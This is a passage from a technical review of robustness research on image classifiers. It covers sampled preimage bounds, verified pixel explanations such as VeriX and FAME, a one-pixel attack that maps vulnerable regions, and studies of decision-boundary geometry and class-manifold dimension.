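### Accepting a small share of errors

A sound inner approximation contains no failing inputs. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this condition to run faster. Its method, RF-ProVe, labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them, then trains many shallow decision trees to predict the labels. Each tree divides the region into boxes. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes that seem to contain only inputs with the desired output and tests each one with fresh random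 inputs, unless the box already holds enough samples. It discards a box if any test input has the wrong output.

The number of test inputs follows from a short calculation. If less than a fraction R of a box has the right output, the chance that n random inputs all have it is below Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ equal to the accepted risk δ gives

n = ln δ / ln R

With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is 1,379. A box that passes this many tests is at least 99.5% correct, with 99.9% confidence. ε-ProVe, the earlier enumeration method by Marzari and colleagues, used the same rule with a single tree of splits, which often broke the region into many small boxes.

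The next table compares methods on VCAS, another aircraft collision-avoidance system, and on Dubinsrejoin, a simulated flight-control task. The goal in both was to cover at least 90% of the inputs that lead to a chosen action.

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Wrongly included | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
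| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The fresh tests matter a good deal. Without them, 3.4% of the volume that RF-ProVe returned for Dubinsrejoin was wrong.

RF-ProVe is fast, but its guarantee is much closer to a sampled violation rate than to a proof. Up to 0.5% of an accepted box may fail, which may be acceptable for ordinary inputs but not under a deliberate attack. The confidence level applies to each box separately, so a few boxes out of many may exceed the 0.5% limit.

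It is also unclear how RF-ProVe compares with PREMAP2, since Marzari and colleagues tested it against the older PREMAP instead. Björklund and colleagues reported PREMAP2 results on some of the same control tasks, but they used different hardware and, for two of the tasks, different input ranges. RF-ProVe has no published results on image classifiers. Marzari and colleagues chose not to test any, arguing that boxes of pixel values mean little to people and that the rival methods already struggle with Dubinsrejoin.

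### The reach of a proof, and whether to trust it

All these methods work only on problems that are small by current standards. The exact ones handled two or three changing inputs on networks of modest size. PREMAP2 handled about a hundred inputs and tens of thousands of units, and Björklund and colleagues leave transformers and larger convolutional networks to future work. Nobody has used any of these methods to map the failures of a large image classifier when every pixel can change, which is how robustness scores are usually measured.

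A proof also applies only to the region in its statement. If PREMAP2 shows that a 4 by 4 patch in one place is harmless, the same patch one pixel to the left needs another proof. A 32 by 32 image has 841 positions for such a patch. At the convolutional network's average of 204 seconds, covering them all would take about two days for one image and still not cover two patches at once or a slight change to the whole picture. The proof also takes the correct label as given. A large enough patch could hide the number on a speed-limit sign, and the image would then no longer support the network's decision, even if that decision stayed the same.

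The verifier may be wrong. Anyone can check a reported failure by running the network on that input, but there is no equally quick way to check a claim that a region is safe. Rounding is one source of error. SyReNN uses floating-point numbers, so it can slightly misplace the corners of a polytope. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest repeating the calculation with exact fractions when precision matters, though this is slower.

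Comparing tools on problems that more than one can solve partly guards against errors. On the three networks for which Marzari and colleagues could compute the exact rate, the approximate intervals all contained it. In the one-pixel test at ε = 0.01, the other exact tool found 77 safe images and 22 unsafe ones before timing out on the last, while Yang and colleagues' method found 78 and 22. These comparisons cover only totals on small problems, and two tools can still make the same mistake.

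## Identifying which parts of one input a changed decision depends on

Most attacks alter every pixel at once, which hides the changes that flipped the decision. Two questions about a single input help to find them. Which features, if changed, can flip the decision? And which features, if held fixed, guarantee it whatever happens to the rest? (A feature is one input value or, in a colour image, usually one pixel.)

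A set of features is a flip set, usually called a contrastive explanation, if some permitted change to those features alone can alter the decision. A set is a guarantee set, usually called an abductive explanation, if holding its features fixed keeps the decision the same under every permitted change to the others. Researchers mostly look for minimal sets, which no longer meet the definition if any one feature is removed.

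### How the two kinds of set fit together

Suppose a rule outputs yes when x₁ holds and either x₂ or x₃ holds, and the input is (1,1,1). Changing x₁ alone flips the answer. Changing only x₂ or only x₃ does not, because the other still holds, but changing both does. The minimal flip sets are therefore {1} and {2,3}. Fixing x₁ and either x₂ or x₃ guarantees a yes whatever the remaining value is, so the minimal guarantee sets are {1,2} and {1,3}.

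Every guarantee set shares a feature with every flip set, both here and in general. If the two had no feature in common, we could change the flip set while holding the guarantee set fixed, and the decision would have to both change and stay the same. Conversely, if a set shares a feature with every flip set, no flip set lies entirely outside it, so changes to the other features can't flip the decision. The minimal guarantee sets are therefore exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every flip set. Likewise, the minimal flip sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every guarantee set.

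Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved an early form of this duality in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019). Their version relates counterexamples to explanations that hold for every input, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes it from the single-input version in the example. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves the single-input version for changes within a budget ε. If an image has no adversarial example within that budget, it has no flip sets, and its only minimal guarantee set is the empty set.

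The duality can also speed up computation. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), finding the flip sets first and then the smallest set that contains at least one member of each is often quicker than searching for the smallest guarantee set directly.

### Building a guarantee set pixel by pixel

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use a verifier to find a minimal guarantee set for an image. Their tool sorts the pixels into a fixed group and a free group. Both start empty, and the tool takes the pixels one at a time:

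1. Let the current pixel and all the free pixels vary by up to ε, and hold every other pixel at its original value.
2. Ask the verifier whether any such change flips the decision.
3. If none does, add the pixel to the free group. Otherwise, add it to the fixed group and keep the adversarial example that the verifier found.

At the end, the fixed group is a guarantee set because the verifier has checked all the free pixels together. Checking them separately would not be enough. In the example, changing x₂ or x₃ alone doesn't flip the answer, but changing both can. If the verifier is complete, the fixed group is also minimal. Each pixel in it was fixed because freeing it along with the pixels already free could flip the decision, and this remains possible as more pixels are freed.

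The order in which VeriX checks the pixels can change the result. Suppose the rule instead outputs yes when x₁ holds, or when x₂ and x₃ both hold. If VeriX starts with x₁, it frees x₁, because x₂ and x₃ still guarantee a yes, and then has to fix both of them. If it starts with x₂ and x₃, it frees both and fixes only x₁. Both results are minimal, although the first fixes twice as many pixels.

VeriX therefore tries to free the least important pixels first. It blanks or inverts each pixel in turn, records how far the network's confidence falls, and then tries the pixels in order from the smallest fall to the largest. The table compares this order with a random one, with ε given as a fraction of the full brightness range.

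| Images | ε | Order | Fixed pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 5% | By sensitivity | 180.6 of 784 | 175 s |
| MNIST digits | 5% | Random | 294.2 of 784 | 157 s |
| Traffic signs | 0.5% | By sensitivity | 357.0 of 1,024 | 854 s |
| Traffic signs | 0.5% | Random | 383.5 of 1,024 | 814 s |

The networks were tiny, with 20 hidden units in the digit classifier and two small convolutional layers followed by a layer of 20 units in the sign classifier. At ε = 3%, VeriX took 83 minutes per digit and 3.6 hours per sign on another small convolutional network. With an incomplete verifier, it took 2.4 hours per image on a sign classifier with about 106,000 ReLU units. The guarantee still holds with an incomplete verifier, but VeriX has to fix every pixel that the verifier can't resolve. On MNIST, switching to an incomplete verifier raised the average number of fixed pixels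 from 181 to 331.

Many of the fixed pixels in the digit images lie in the black background. Wu, Wu and Barrett suggest that these pixels matter because white pixels there could indicate another digit, such as an 8 or a 5. This is plausible, but any such interpretation depends partly on the order in which the pixels are tested, because a pixel missing from one guarantee set may belong to another, as x₃ does in the first example. Only the pixels that can flip the decision on their own, like x₁, belong to every guarantee set.

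The VeriX paper also compares its method with Anchors, an older tool that picks out image segments by sampling. Only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations for digits, and 15 of 100 for signs, survived 1,000 attempts to change the decision by overlaying other images. VeriX's sets are all guaranteed to preserve the decision, but only against changes within ε, a far milder test than overlaying another image.

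### Faster searches since 2024

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made the search faster with VeriX+, a new version. It ranks pixels by a proven bound on how much changing each one within ε can lower the correct class's score. It tests pixels in batches, splitting a batch in half only if the test fails, and checks the most likely wrong classes first. The table shows averages for convolutional networks, excluding images on which no change within ε flips the decision.

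| Images | ε | Fixed pixels, VeriX | Fixed pixels, VeriX+ | Time, VeriX | Time, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 105.7 | 100.8 | 439 s | 42 s |
| Traffic signs | 1% | 569.0 | 355.8 | 1,898 s | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 664.8 | 553.5 | 1,617 s | 371 s |

Even the improved sets can be too large to explain much. On CIFAR-10, the tool had to fix more than half of the 1,024 pixels to keep the decision the same under changes of about 2.5 brightness levels in the others.

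The size of a guarantee set may still indicate which images are fragile. For a fully connected MNIST network, the sets averaged 177 pixels for correctly classified images and 399 for misclassified ones. Adversarial training reduced the average for correctly classified images to 128. These averages understate the improvement because they leave out robust images, whose share rose from 4% to 52.3%. Counting each robust image as needing no fixed pixels would give averages of about 170 before adversarial training and 61 after.

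Two later methods reduce the computation each proof needs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges units that behave alike into a much smaller network whose outputs are ranges that enclose the original outputs. Any guarantee set for the small network also works for the original. If a proof fails on the small network, the set might still work for the original, so the method gradually enlarges the small network and shrinks the guarantee set until it is minimal for the original network.

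*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once, so it doesn't have to choose an order for them. It uses linear bounds like those in PREMAP2 to calculate an upper limit on how much each pixel can reduce the logit gap. Suppose the proven gap is 0.5 and three pixels can reduce it by at most 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The method can free the first two together, since their total is 0.3, but not all three, since their total is 0.6. If there are several rival classes, the pixels must meet this condition for each one, and the method looks for the largest group that does.

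This method can't free any pixels if the bounds are too loose, so it first assumes that only a limited number of pixels change. It then tests the remaining pixels one at a time. Boumazouza and colleagues report smaller sets and shorter times than VeriX+, and say they produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a standard deep architecture, on CIFAR-10. The sets carry a full guarantee but may contain unnecessary pixels, which an optional run of VeriX+ can remove.

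### Mapping vulnerable pixels with an attack

An attack can search for flip sets without a verifier. *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) introduces the Vulnerable Region Discovery Attack (VrdAttack), which changes one pixel at a time to any colour and collects the pixels that can each flip the decision alone. These pixels, which may be scattered across the image, make up its "vulnerable region". The budget differs from the usual ε because the attacker may change one pixel completely but can't change the others.

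The attack keeps a population of candidates, 200 for a CIFAR-10 image, each with a position and a colour. In each of 100 rounds, it combines existing candidates into new ones and keeps the best half. A candidate's score rises as the network's confidence in the correct class falls. Without a correction, the candidates soon cluster around a few very weak pixels, so VrdAttack divides each score by a measure of crowding. On CIFAR-10, this measure starts at 1 and rises by 1 − d/4 for every other candidate at a distance d of less than four pixels. For example, the score of a candidate with one neighbour two pixels away drops from 0.9 to 0.9/1.5 = 0.6.

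Zhao and colleagues tested 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and 500 from ImageNet.

| Network | Data | Images with a vulnerable pixel | Vulnerable pixels found per such image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 28.4% | 37.3 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 32.6% | 40.8 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 60.2% | 41.7 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 11.7% | 28.5 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 10.7% | 21.6 |

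Ten runs of an earlier one-pixel attack, which has no crowding penalty, succeeded on nearly as many ResNet18 images (27.2%) but found an average of only 1.3 vulnerable pixels in each.

On a new sample of CIFAR-10 images, between 61% and 67% of the vulnerable images had at least one vulnerable pixel in the background. The background held 29% to 40% of all vulnerable pixels, depending on the network. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the networks rely on irrelevant details, but the figures mean little unless we know how much of the image is background. If the background covered 60% of a typical image and held 30% of the vulnerable pixels, a pixel on the object would be 3.5 times as likely to be vulnerable as a pixel in the background.

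The class patterns are better evidence that context matters. Ships, planes and birds had the most background failures. Changes to the background could switch the decision from ship to plane, while switches between cat and dog came mostly from changes to pixels on the animal itself. In a sample of the training images, sky appeared in 81% of the plane pictures and sea in 90% of the ship pictures.

The three CIFAR-10 networks shared few vulnerabilities. Only 9.8% of the images were vulnerable in all three, and the networks' vulnerable pixels overlapped by 1.2%. Some of the mismatch may come from the random search, which finds only some of each network's vulnerable pixels.

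Adversarial training reduced the share of images on which ResNet18 was vulnerable from 28.4% to 14.0% with PGD and 9.7% with TRADES. The background's share of vulnerable pixels rose from 29% to about half. Combining the published averages suggests this happened because the number of vulnerable pixels fell faster on the object than in the background. The object's count fell from about 7.5 per tested image to 2.1 with PGD and 0.8 with TRADES, while the background's fell from about 3.1 to 2.0 and 0.9.

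### Comparison with saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap showing which parts of an image most influence a decision. Zhao and colleagues compared the vulnerable regions they found with maps from two standard methods, Grad-CAM and Full-Grad. Grad-CAM combines the activations of a convolutional layer with the gradient of the class score and marks broad areas, while Full-Grad adds up gradients from every layer to make a finer map. In the example images, some vulnerable pixels lie outside the areas that these methods highlight.

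The evidence is a handful of pictures with no measure of overlap, so it is unclear how common the mismatch is. Some mismatch is expected because both saliency methods use gradients at the original image, which describe the effect of tiny changes, while VrdAttack may turn a black pixel white. A saliency map can be a fair account of the original decision and still miss pixels that could overturn it. It doesn't establish a flip set or a guarantee set, so a dark area on the map is not evidence that the area is safe.

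### Ruling out the rest of the image

A successful attack confined to one region proves that the region is a flip set, but not that the rest of the image is harmless. In the first example, an attack on x₁ succeeds, but an attacker can still flip the decision through x₂ and x₃ when x₁ is fixed. To rule out the rest of the image, a verifier has to hold the region fixed and prove that no permitted change elsewhere flips the decision. The region is then a guarantee set.

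For an attacker who can change only one pixel, the complete list of vulnerable pixels would be such a set, but VrdAttack can't prove that its list is complete. A search can miss a vulnerable pixel by trying too few colours. When Zhao and colleagues searched every pixel but tested only a few dozen colours at each, they found 23.3 vulnerable pixels per vulnerable ResNet18 image instead of 37.3.

Even a complete list of vulnerable single pixels would not cover larger changes. When Zhao and colleagues let the attack change a 2-by-2 patch of pixels, its success rate on ResNet18 rose from 28.4% to 51.2%, so many images with no known vulnerable pixel probably have a vulnerable patch. Proof takes a lot of computation even for single pixels. Yang and colleagues' exact method timed out on some images when only one pixel could vary, and a full one-pixel guarantee would have to cover all 1,024 positions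 and the whole colour range.

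## Measuring the decision boundary around test images

Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about the shape of the misclassified region next to an image, which a list of vulnerable pixels does not describe. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, trace three views to earlier papers. By their account, Szegedy and colleagues (2014) held that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets inside a region of correct decisions. Yu and colleagues (2019), who built the "Weakness into a Strength" detector that a repaired attack later defeated, attributed adversarial examples to sharp protrusions of the decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues, and several groups after them, argued that adversarial examples fill broad, dense regions.

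The size and shape of a failing region affect what a repair has to do. Retraining on a few failing points might remove a pocket or a spike, but probably not a broad region. An attacker also needs less precision to hit a broad region.

### Testing for small pockets

*Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) tested region classification, a defence that labels an input by a majority vote over random points near it. This defence would work well if adversarial examples sat in small pockets, because most of the random points would fall outside the pocket and get the correct label. The CIFAR-10 tests used 100 points and moved each colour value by up to 5.1 brightness levels. Against an attack that makes the smallest change it can, the vote was right for 71% of images.

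He and colleagues then wrote an attack, OptMargin, that looks for an altered image that the network misclassifies along with 19 slightly shifted copies of it. OptMargin changed the image by 1.13 brightness levels on average (root mean square), compared with 0.82 for the smallest-change attack. Region classification correctly labeled only 5% of the resulting images. A slightly larger change was therefore usually enough to reach a point where the network also misclassifies most nearby points.

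This is good evidence against tiny pockets, but it doesn't show that the region has an unusual shape. The extra change has an L2 length of about 0.07, while the random noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.012 in any one direction. An example 0.07 behind a flat boundary would be almost six standard deviations from that boundary, so the vote would fail there too.

He and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary from each CIFAR-10 image along 1,000 random perpendicular directions. Most directions soon led back to the original class when they started from an adversarial example made with the smallest change. The boundary was further away from unmodified test images. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from these images on CIFAR-10 but closer on MNIST, so training that protects against attacks can make a network more sensitive to random changes.

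### Fifty directions to the boundary

Random directions rarely point at the nearest part of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues therefore searched for the directions in which it is closest. They compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same ResNet-50 design, one with standard training and one with adversarial training at a perturbation size of 0.5 (presumably in the L2 norm). They used 100 test images, ten from each class, that both networks classify correctly. For each image, the method has four steps:

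1. Find the smallest change, in L2 length, that makes the network misclassify the image without pushing any colour value out of range.
2. Find the smallest such change at right angles to the one already found.
3. Continue in the same way, keeping each new change at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.
4. Pick 100 random directions within the 50-dimensional subspace that these changes span, and locate the boundary along each one by binary search.

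The table shows the share of the 100 images that have a boundary within a given distance along the first and tenth directions. Paiton and colleagues publish these results as accuracies, and dividing them by each network's accuracy on unmodified images gives the shares.

| L2 distance | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
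| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 values, moves each value by little more than one brightness level. For 89 of the 100 images, the standard network's boundary is within 0.25 of the image even in the tenth direction. The distance grows slowly in later directions. A person can notice the changes only from around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, and beyond the 50th for the standard one.

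The search may miss closer boundary points, so all these distances are upper limits, which makes it fairly safe to conclude that the boundary is close. Treating every boundary point as an adversarial example is less safe, because some of the longer changes alter what the picture shows. After a change of length 1.12, a person could mistake one ship for a car at first glance, while a horse changed by 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

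A single flat boundary could not produce these results if the search worked perfectly. The first direction would point straight at the boundary, and every direction at right angles to the first would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. Even with a separate flat boundary for each of the nine wrong classes, the search would find at most nine directions.

An imperfect search could choose directions that all tilt slightly towards the same flat boundary. Ten equally tilted directions would each cross the boundary at √10, or about 3.2, times its true distance from the image, so ten crossings within 0.25 would require a boundary within 0.08. But for at least 43 of the 100 images, the nearest crossing found was more than 0.1 away and the tenth was still within 0.25. Either the search missed a much closer point on the boundary for those images, or the boundary surrounds them on several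 sides.

### The boundary between those directions

Even if the boundary is close to the image along fifty orthogonal directions, it could be far away between them. The random directions in step 4 test for this, because most of them lie between the original fifty. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary is usually close in these directions too, and that its distance increases smoothly as they add dimensions to the subspace. In a minority of cases, it is much further away between the original directions. The adversarially trained network showed less of this variation.

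Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict both the isolated-pocket view and the protrusion view. The results are convincing evidence against a single pocket or a single spike, but the evidence about the space in between is weaker because they left out every direction in which the boundary lies outside the valid range of pixel values. The remaining directions made up as little as 40% of the sample for the standard network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Some loss is unavoidable, since half of all directions point away from a flat boundary. But a larger change to an image is more likely to leave the valid range, so the excluded directions are probably those in which the boundary is furthest away.

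This problem was worse on MNIST, where many pixels are already fully black or white. In one set of six-dimensional subspaces, 90% of the sampled directions left the valid range. The search also found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the MNIST images.

The binary search finds where the decision changes but doesn't measure how far the wrong region extends beyond that point, so a thin region of errors would give the same distance as a deep one. OptMargin partly addresses this, since the points it finds are surrounded by wrong decisions for some distance.

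The training method affected the distances much more than the choice of network did. Under standard training, the much larger WideResNet-70-16 gave similar results to ResNet-50. On MNIST, Paiton and colleagues trained networks with five random seeds and measured one image on each. The distances varied less between seeds than between images, which fits the suggestion that small shifts in margin cause the large differences between seeds in Le and Cao's certified scores.

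### How sharply the boundary bends

A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R, so a small circle bends sharply, and a straight line has zero curvature. A decision boundary in 3,072 dimensions can bend by a different amount in each of the 3,071 directions along its surface, and these amounts are called its principal curvatures. Paiton and colleagues treat a curvature as positive where the boundary bends in around the image and negative where it bends away.

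A little geometry shows how a bend brings the boundary within reach of other directions. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance d and the boundary follows a circle of radius R around the image's side. A direction at right angles then meets it at distance

√(2Rd − d²)

With d = 0.1 and R = 0.36, the crossing is at about 0.25. With R = 5 it is at about 1, and with a flat boundary there is no crossing. The radius can't be smaller than d, because such a tight circle would curve back towards the image and another point on it would be nearest.

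Measuring curvature requires second derivatives, which are undefined where ReLU units switch. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained versions of the two ResNet-50 networks with ELU, a smooth unit, and measured curvature for 50 images in ten directions each. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. The boundary was much flatter after adversarial training. It was also flatter between two test images than between a test image and an adversarial example. The boundary bent more strongly within the subspaces found by the attack than in random subspaces.

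For the standard network, the average curvature near test images tended to be negative, even within the subspaces found by the attack. This seems inconsistent with the distances, because a boundary that bends away from the image should be harder to reach in orthogonal directions. But curvature describes the boundary only close to one point, so the boundary may turn back further out, or the orthogonal directions may lead to different classes.

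The link between flatness and robustness is also only a correlation here, because adversarial training changed both. Flattening alone may improve robustness less. In the margin-drop experiments on image encoders, penalizing curvature helped much less than a method that preserved more of the logit gap.

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature were wrong, and they show this on spheres of radius R, where every principal curvature is 1/R. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, a formula from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli was off by about 150 on average, and one from Poole and colleagues (2016) by 0.1. The new formula was correct to within rounding. However, the error of the 2016 formula always equals the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions, as it would if one extra zero were included among otherwise correct values. An error of that size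 would hardly matter in 3,072 dimensions, so the correction seems important only for the thesis formula.

### Which wrong classes are nearby

The 50 directions also show which classes border an image. Paiton and colleagues summarise the mix of classes as an entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same wrong class and highest if all nine wrong classes are equally common. If they used natural logarithms, the maximum is about 2.2.

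| Class of the test image | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | WideResNet, standard | WideResNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Average of all ten | 1.52 | 1.70 | 1.59 | 1.66 |

For deer, the rise in entropy on ResNet-50 is equivalent to going from about four equally common neighbours to about seven. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training brings a wider range of classes close to an image, and that their closeness depends less on visual similarity. The entropy rose for eight classes on ResNet-50 but only six on WideResNet, and for cats it rose on one network and fell on the other. With ten images per class, the general trend is uncertain and the results for individual classes are not reliable.

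This is consistent with Schwinn and colleagues' finding that robust networks mostly confuse a few pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs. They recorded only the class in which each attack ended, and an image can have an obvious nearest wrong class and still have many others a little further away.

### Why random noise seldom reaches these regions

Random noise rarely causes an error, even though the boundary is close in 50 directions, because those directions are a tiny part of the 3,072-dimensional space. On average, a random direction has only 50/3,072 of its squared length, or about 1.6%, inside a given 50-dimensional subspace. Noise of length 1 therefore has a component of only about 0.13 there.

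The *PRBench* tests provide a rough check. On CIFAR-10, uniform noise with a radius of 0.03 has a typical length of 0.96, and its component inside such a subspace has a length of about 0.12. The boundary is often further away than 0.12, even in the directions the attack chose, and the standard network in *PRBench* classified 97.64% of the noisy copies correctly. At a radius of 0.12, the component inside the subspace grows to about 0.49. The standard ResNet-50 had a boundary within 0.5 of every image in the tenth direction, and the *PRBench* network's score fell to 47.07%. This comparison shows only that the figures are compatible, because the two networks have different designs and the other 3,022 dimensions also contribute errors.

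The failing region can therefore be broad within the subspace that an attack uses and still fill very little of the neighbourhood. This agrees with the flat-boundary calculation for Gaussian noise, in which the nearest error was much closer than a typical noisy image.

### The dimension of everything a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues study the whole set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class, rather than starting at an image and looking for the nearest error. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold and include every input with a class probability above 0.9. They hypothesize that this set has so many dimensions that it comes close to every possible image, including images of other classes.

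To sample it, they fill an image with uniform random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the class probability, keeping all values in range. They stop when the probability passes 0.9. After collecting a million such images per class, they measure how many dimensions the images spread over, using the participation ratio:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

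Each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the dimension is 36/18, or 2, which is less than 3 because one direction has most of the variance. If all the variances are equal, the dimension is the number of directions.

| Samples | Input values | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | About 10 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | About 3,060 |
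| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | About 250 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | About 20 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | Over 130,000 |

A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gives at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. The figures for networks are lower limits because a reliable estimate would need far more samples.

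Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why a high dimension would bring the set close to every image. They treat the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in a D-dimensional space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid, and the second term counts as zero if R is larger than √(d/6). The sixths appear because two independent random values between 0 and 1 have an expected squared difference of 1/6. In the D − d dimensions that the ellipsoid does not occupy, nothing can reduce this difference. In the other d dimensions, the ellipsoid can extend towards the image.

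The squared distance is about 510 for a 10-dimensional ellipsoid in the CIFAR-10 space, and Salvatore and colleagues give about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The formula itself gives about 11 for the ellipsoids in their simulation, because it replaces each one with a sphere. The distance falls steeply either way, but a squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7. In Paiton and colleagues' standard network, almost every image had an error within a distance of 0.25, which is 1/28 of that. High dimension alone therefore doesn't fully explain why adversarial examples are so close.

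A set's high dimension also doesn't mean that it fills most of image space. Salvatore and colleagues write that a 3,060-dimensional set fills nearly all of it, but all ten classes have sets of about this dimension. These sets do not overlap, because two classes cannot both have a probability above 0.9, so on average each fills at most a tenth of the space.

### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise

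The measured dimension may depend heavily on where the search begins. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A million unmodified noise images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. The standard network's score of about 3,060 is almost the same.

This would be expected if the search barely moves the noise. Salvatore and colleagues report that the distance from the starting point to the finished sample approaches zero for the sets with the highest dimensions, so for a standard network the finished samples are still mostly the original noise. If the search started from single-colour images, which differ in only three numbers, and moved them just as little, the same formula would give a dimension of about 3.

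Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search towards the truck class from natural images instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter but closely followed those from noise. They do not report the participation ratio of these samples, so they don't show whether the starting point affects dimension. They also ran the search on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A string of random letters produced a set with as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom", which suggests that the dimension comes from the starting noise.

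The comparison with photographs has a similar problem. The photographs in CIFAR-10 vary along about ten dimensions, but the full set of images that people would call a cat has far more. Adding faint noise to a photograph of a cat leaves a picture that people still recognise as a cat, and that noise can vary in all 3,072 dimensions.

The low values for robust networks are still meaningful. Their samples began as the same noise and ended with a participation ratio of about 250, so the search must have changed them a great deal. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, a few of the results for deer, dogs and horses looked like real animals. The sets for those classes had dimensions of 80, 133 and 140. The participation ratio seems to measure how much structure the search has to add to noise before the network becomes confident, which is a reasonable thing to measure in a robust network.

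### Correlation across 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found support for both. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and lower-dimensional sets lay further from random starting points. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet.

These two confirmations are not independent. The length of the search could produce much of the correlation between distance and dimension, because a noise image that barely moves stays close to its starting point and keeps nearly all its dimensions, while one that has to change a lot ends up further away and usually loses dimensions.

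The robust networks' lower confidence is another possible cause. They typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for standard networks, so a threshold of 0.9 is well above their usual confidence. For the network at the top of RobustBench, the search never reached the threshold for horses.

Rescaling the logits also changes confidence without changing robustness. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 requires a logit gap of about 2.2. If every logit were halved, an image would need an original gap of 4.4 to reach 0.9. The set of images above that threshold would shrink and its measured dimension could change, while robust accuracy stayed the same. A fairer comparison would set the threshold separately for each network, for example at its median confidence on correctly classified photographs.

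Salvatore and colleagues go beyond correlation when they suggest that robustness requires a dimension close to that of natural images. This is hard to reconcile with one of their own networks, which has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, compared with zero for the standard network, even though its set for frogs still has a dimension of 3,016. At least for that class, much of the gain in robustness apparently came before the dimension fell very far.

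*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, found a trend in the opposite direction. The researchers started from a training image of another class rather than from noise, drew a random low-dimensional plane through it, and searched that plane for an input that the network assigned to the target class. In three dimensions, a line and a plane normally meet because their dimensions add up to three. By the same logic, if the search starts to succeed in planes of dimension k, the class region has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − k.

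For a standard CIFAR-10 network, every class had an effective dimension above 3,000, so random planes of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach a confident region of any class. This supports the claim that confident regions are easy to reach from almost anywhere, and Fort and colleagues report that the starting point made no difference. But their search didn't limit the size of the perturbation, so it doesn't show that these regions are close to the starting point.

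In their comparison of many networks, those with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to Gaussian noise and did better on a standard test set with 15 kinds of image corruption. Networks with more training data or wider layers also had higher-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues do not discuss this result. The two studies measure dimension differently and test different kinds of robustness, so both could be right, but low dimension can't be a general sign of a robust network.

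To establish a cause, researchers would have to change the dimension directly. They could penalize it during training, keep the network's confidence fixed, and check whether accuracy under AutoAttack rises. Salvatore and colleagues say that other training methods could reduce the dimension, but none of their 18 networks was trained to reduce it.

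## Experiments on which training features bring the boundary close

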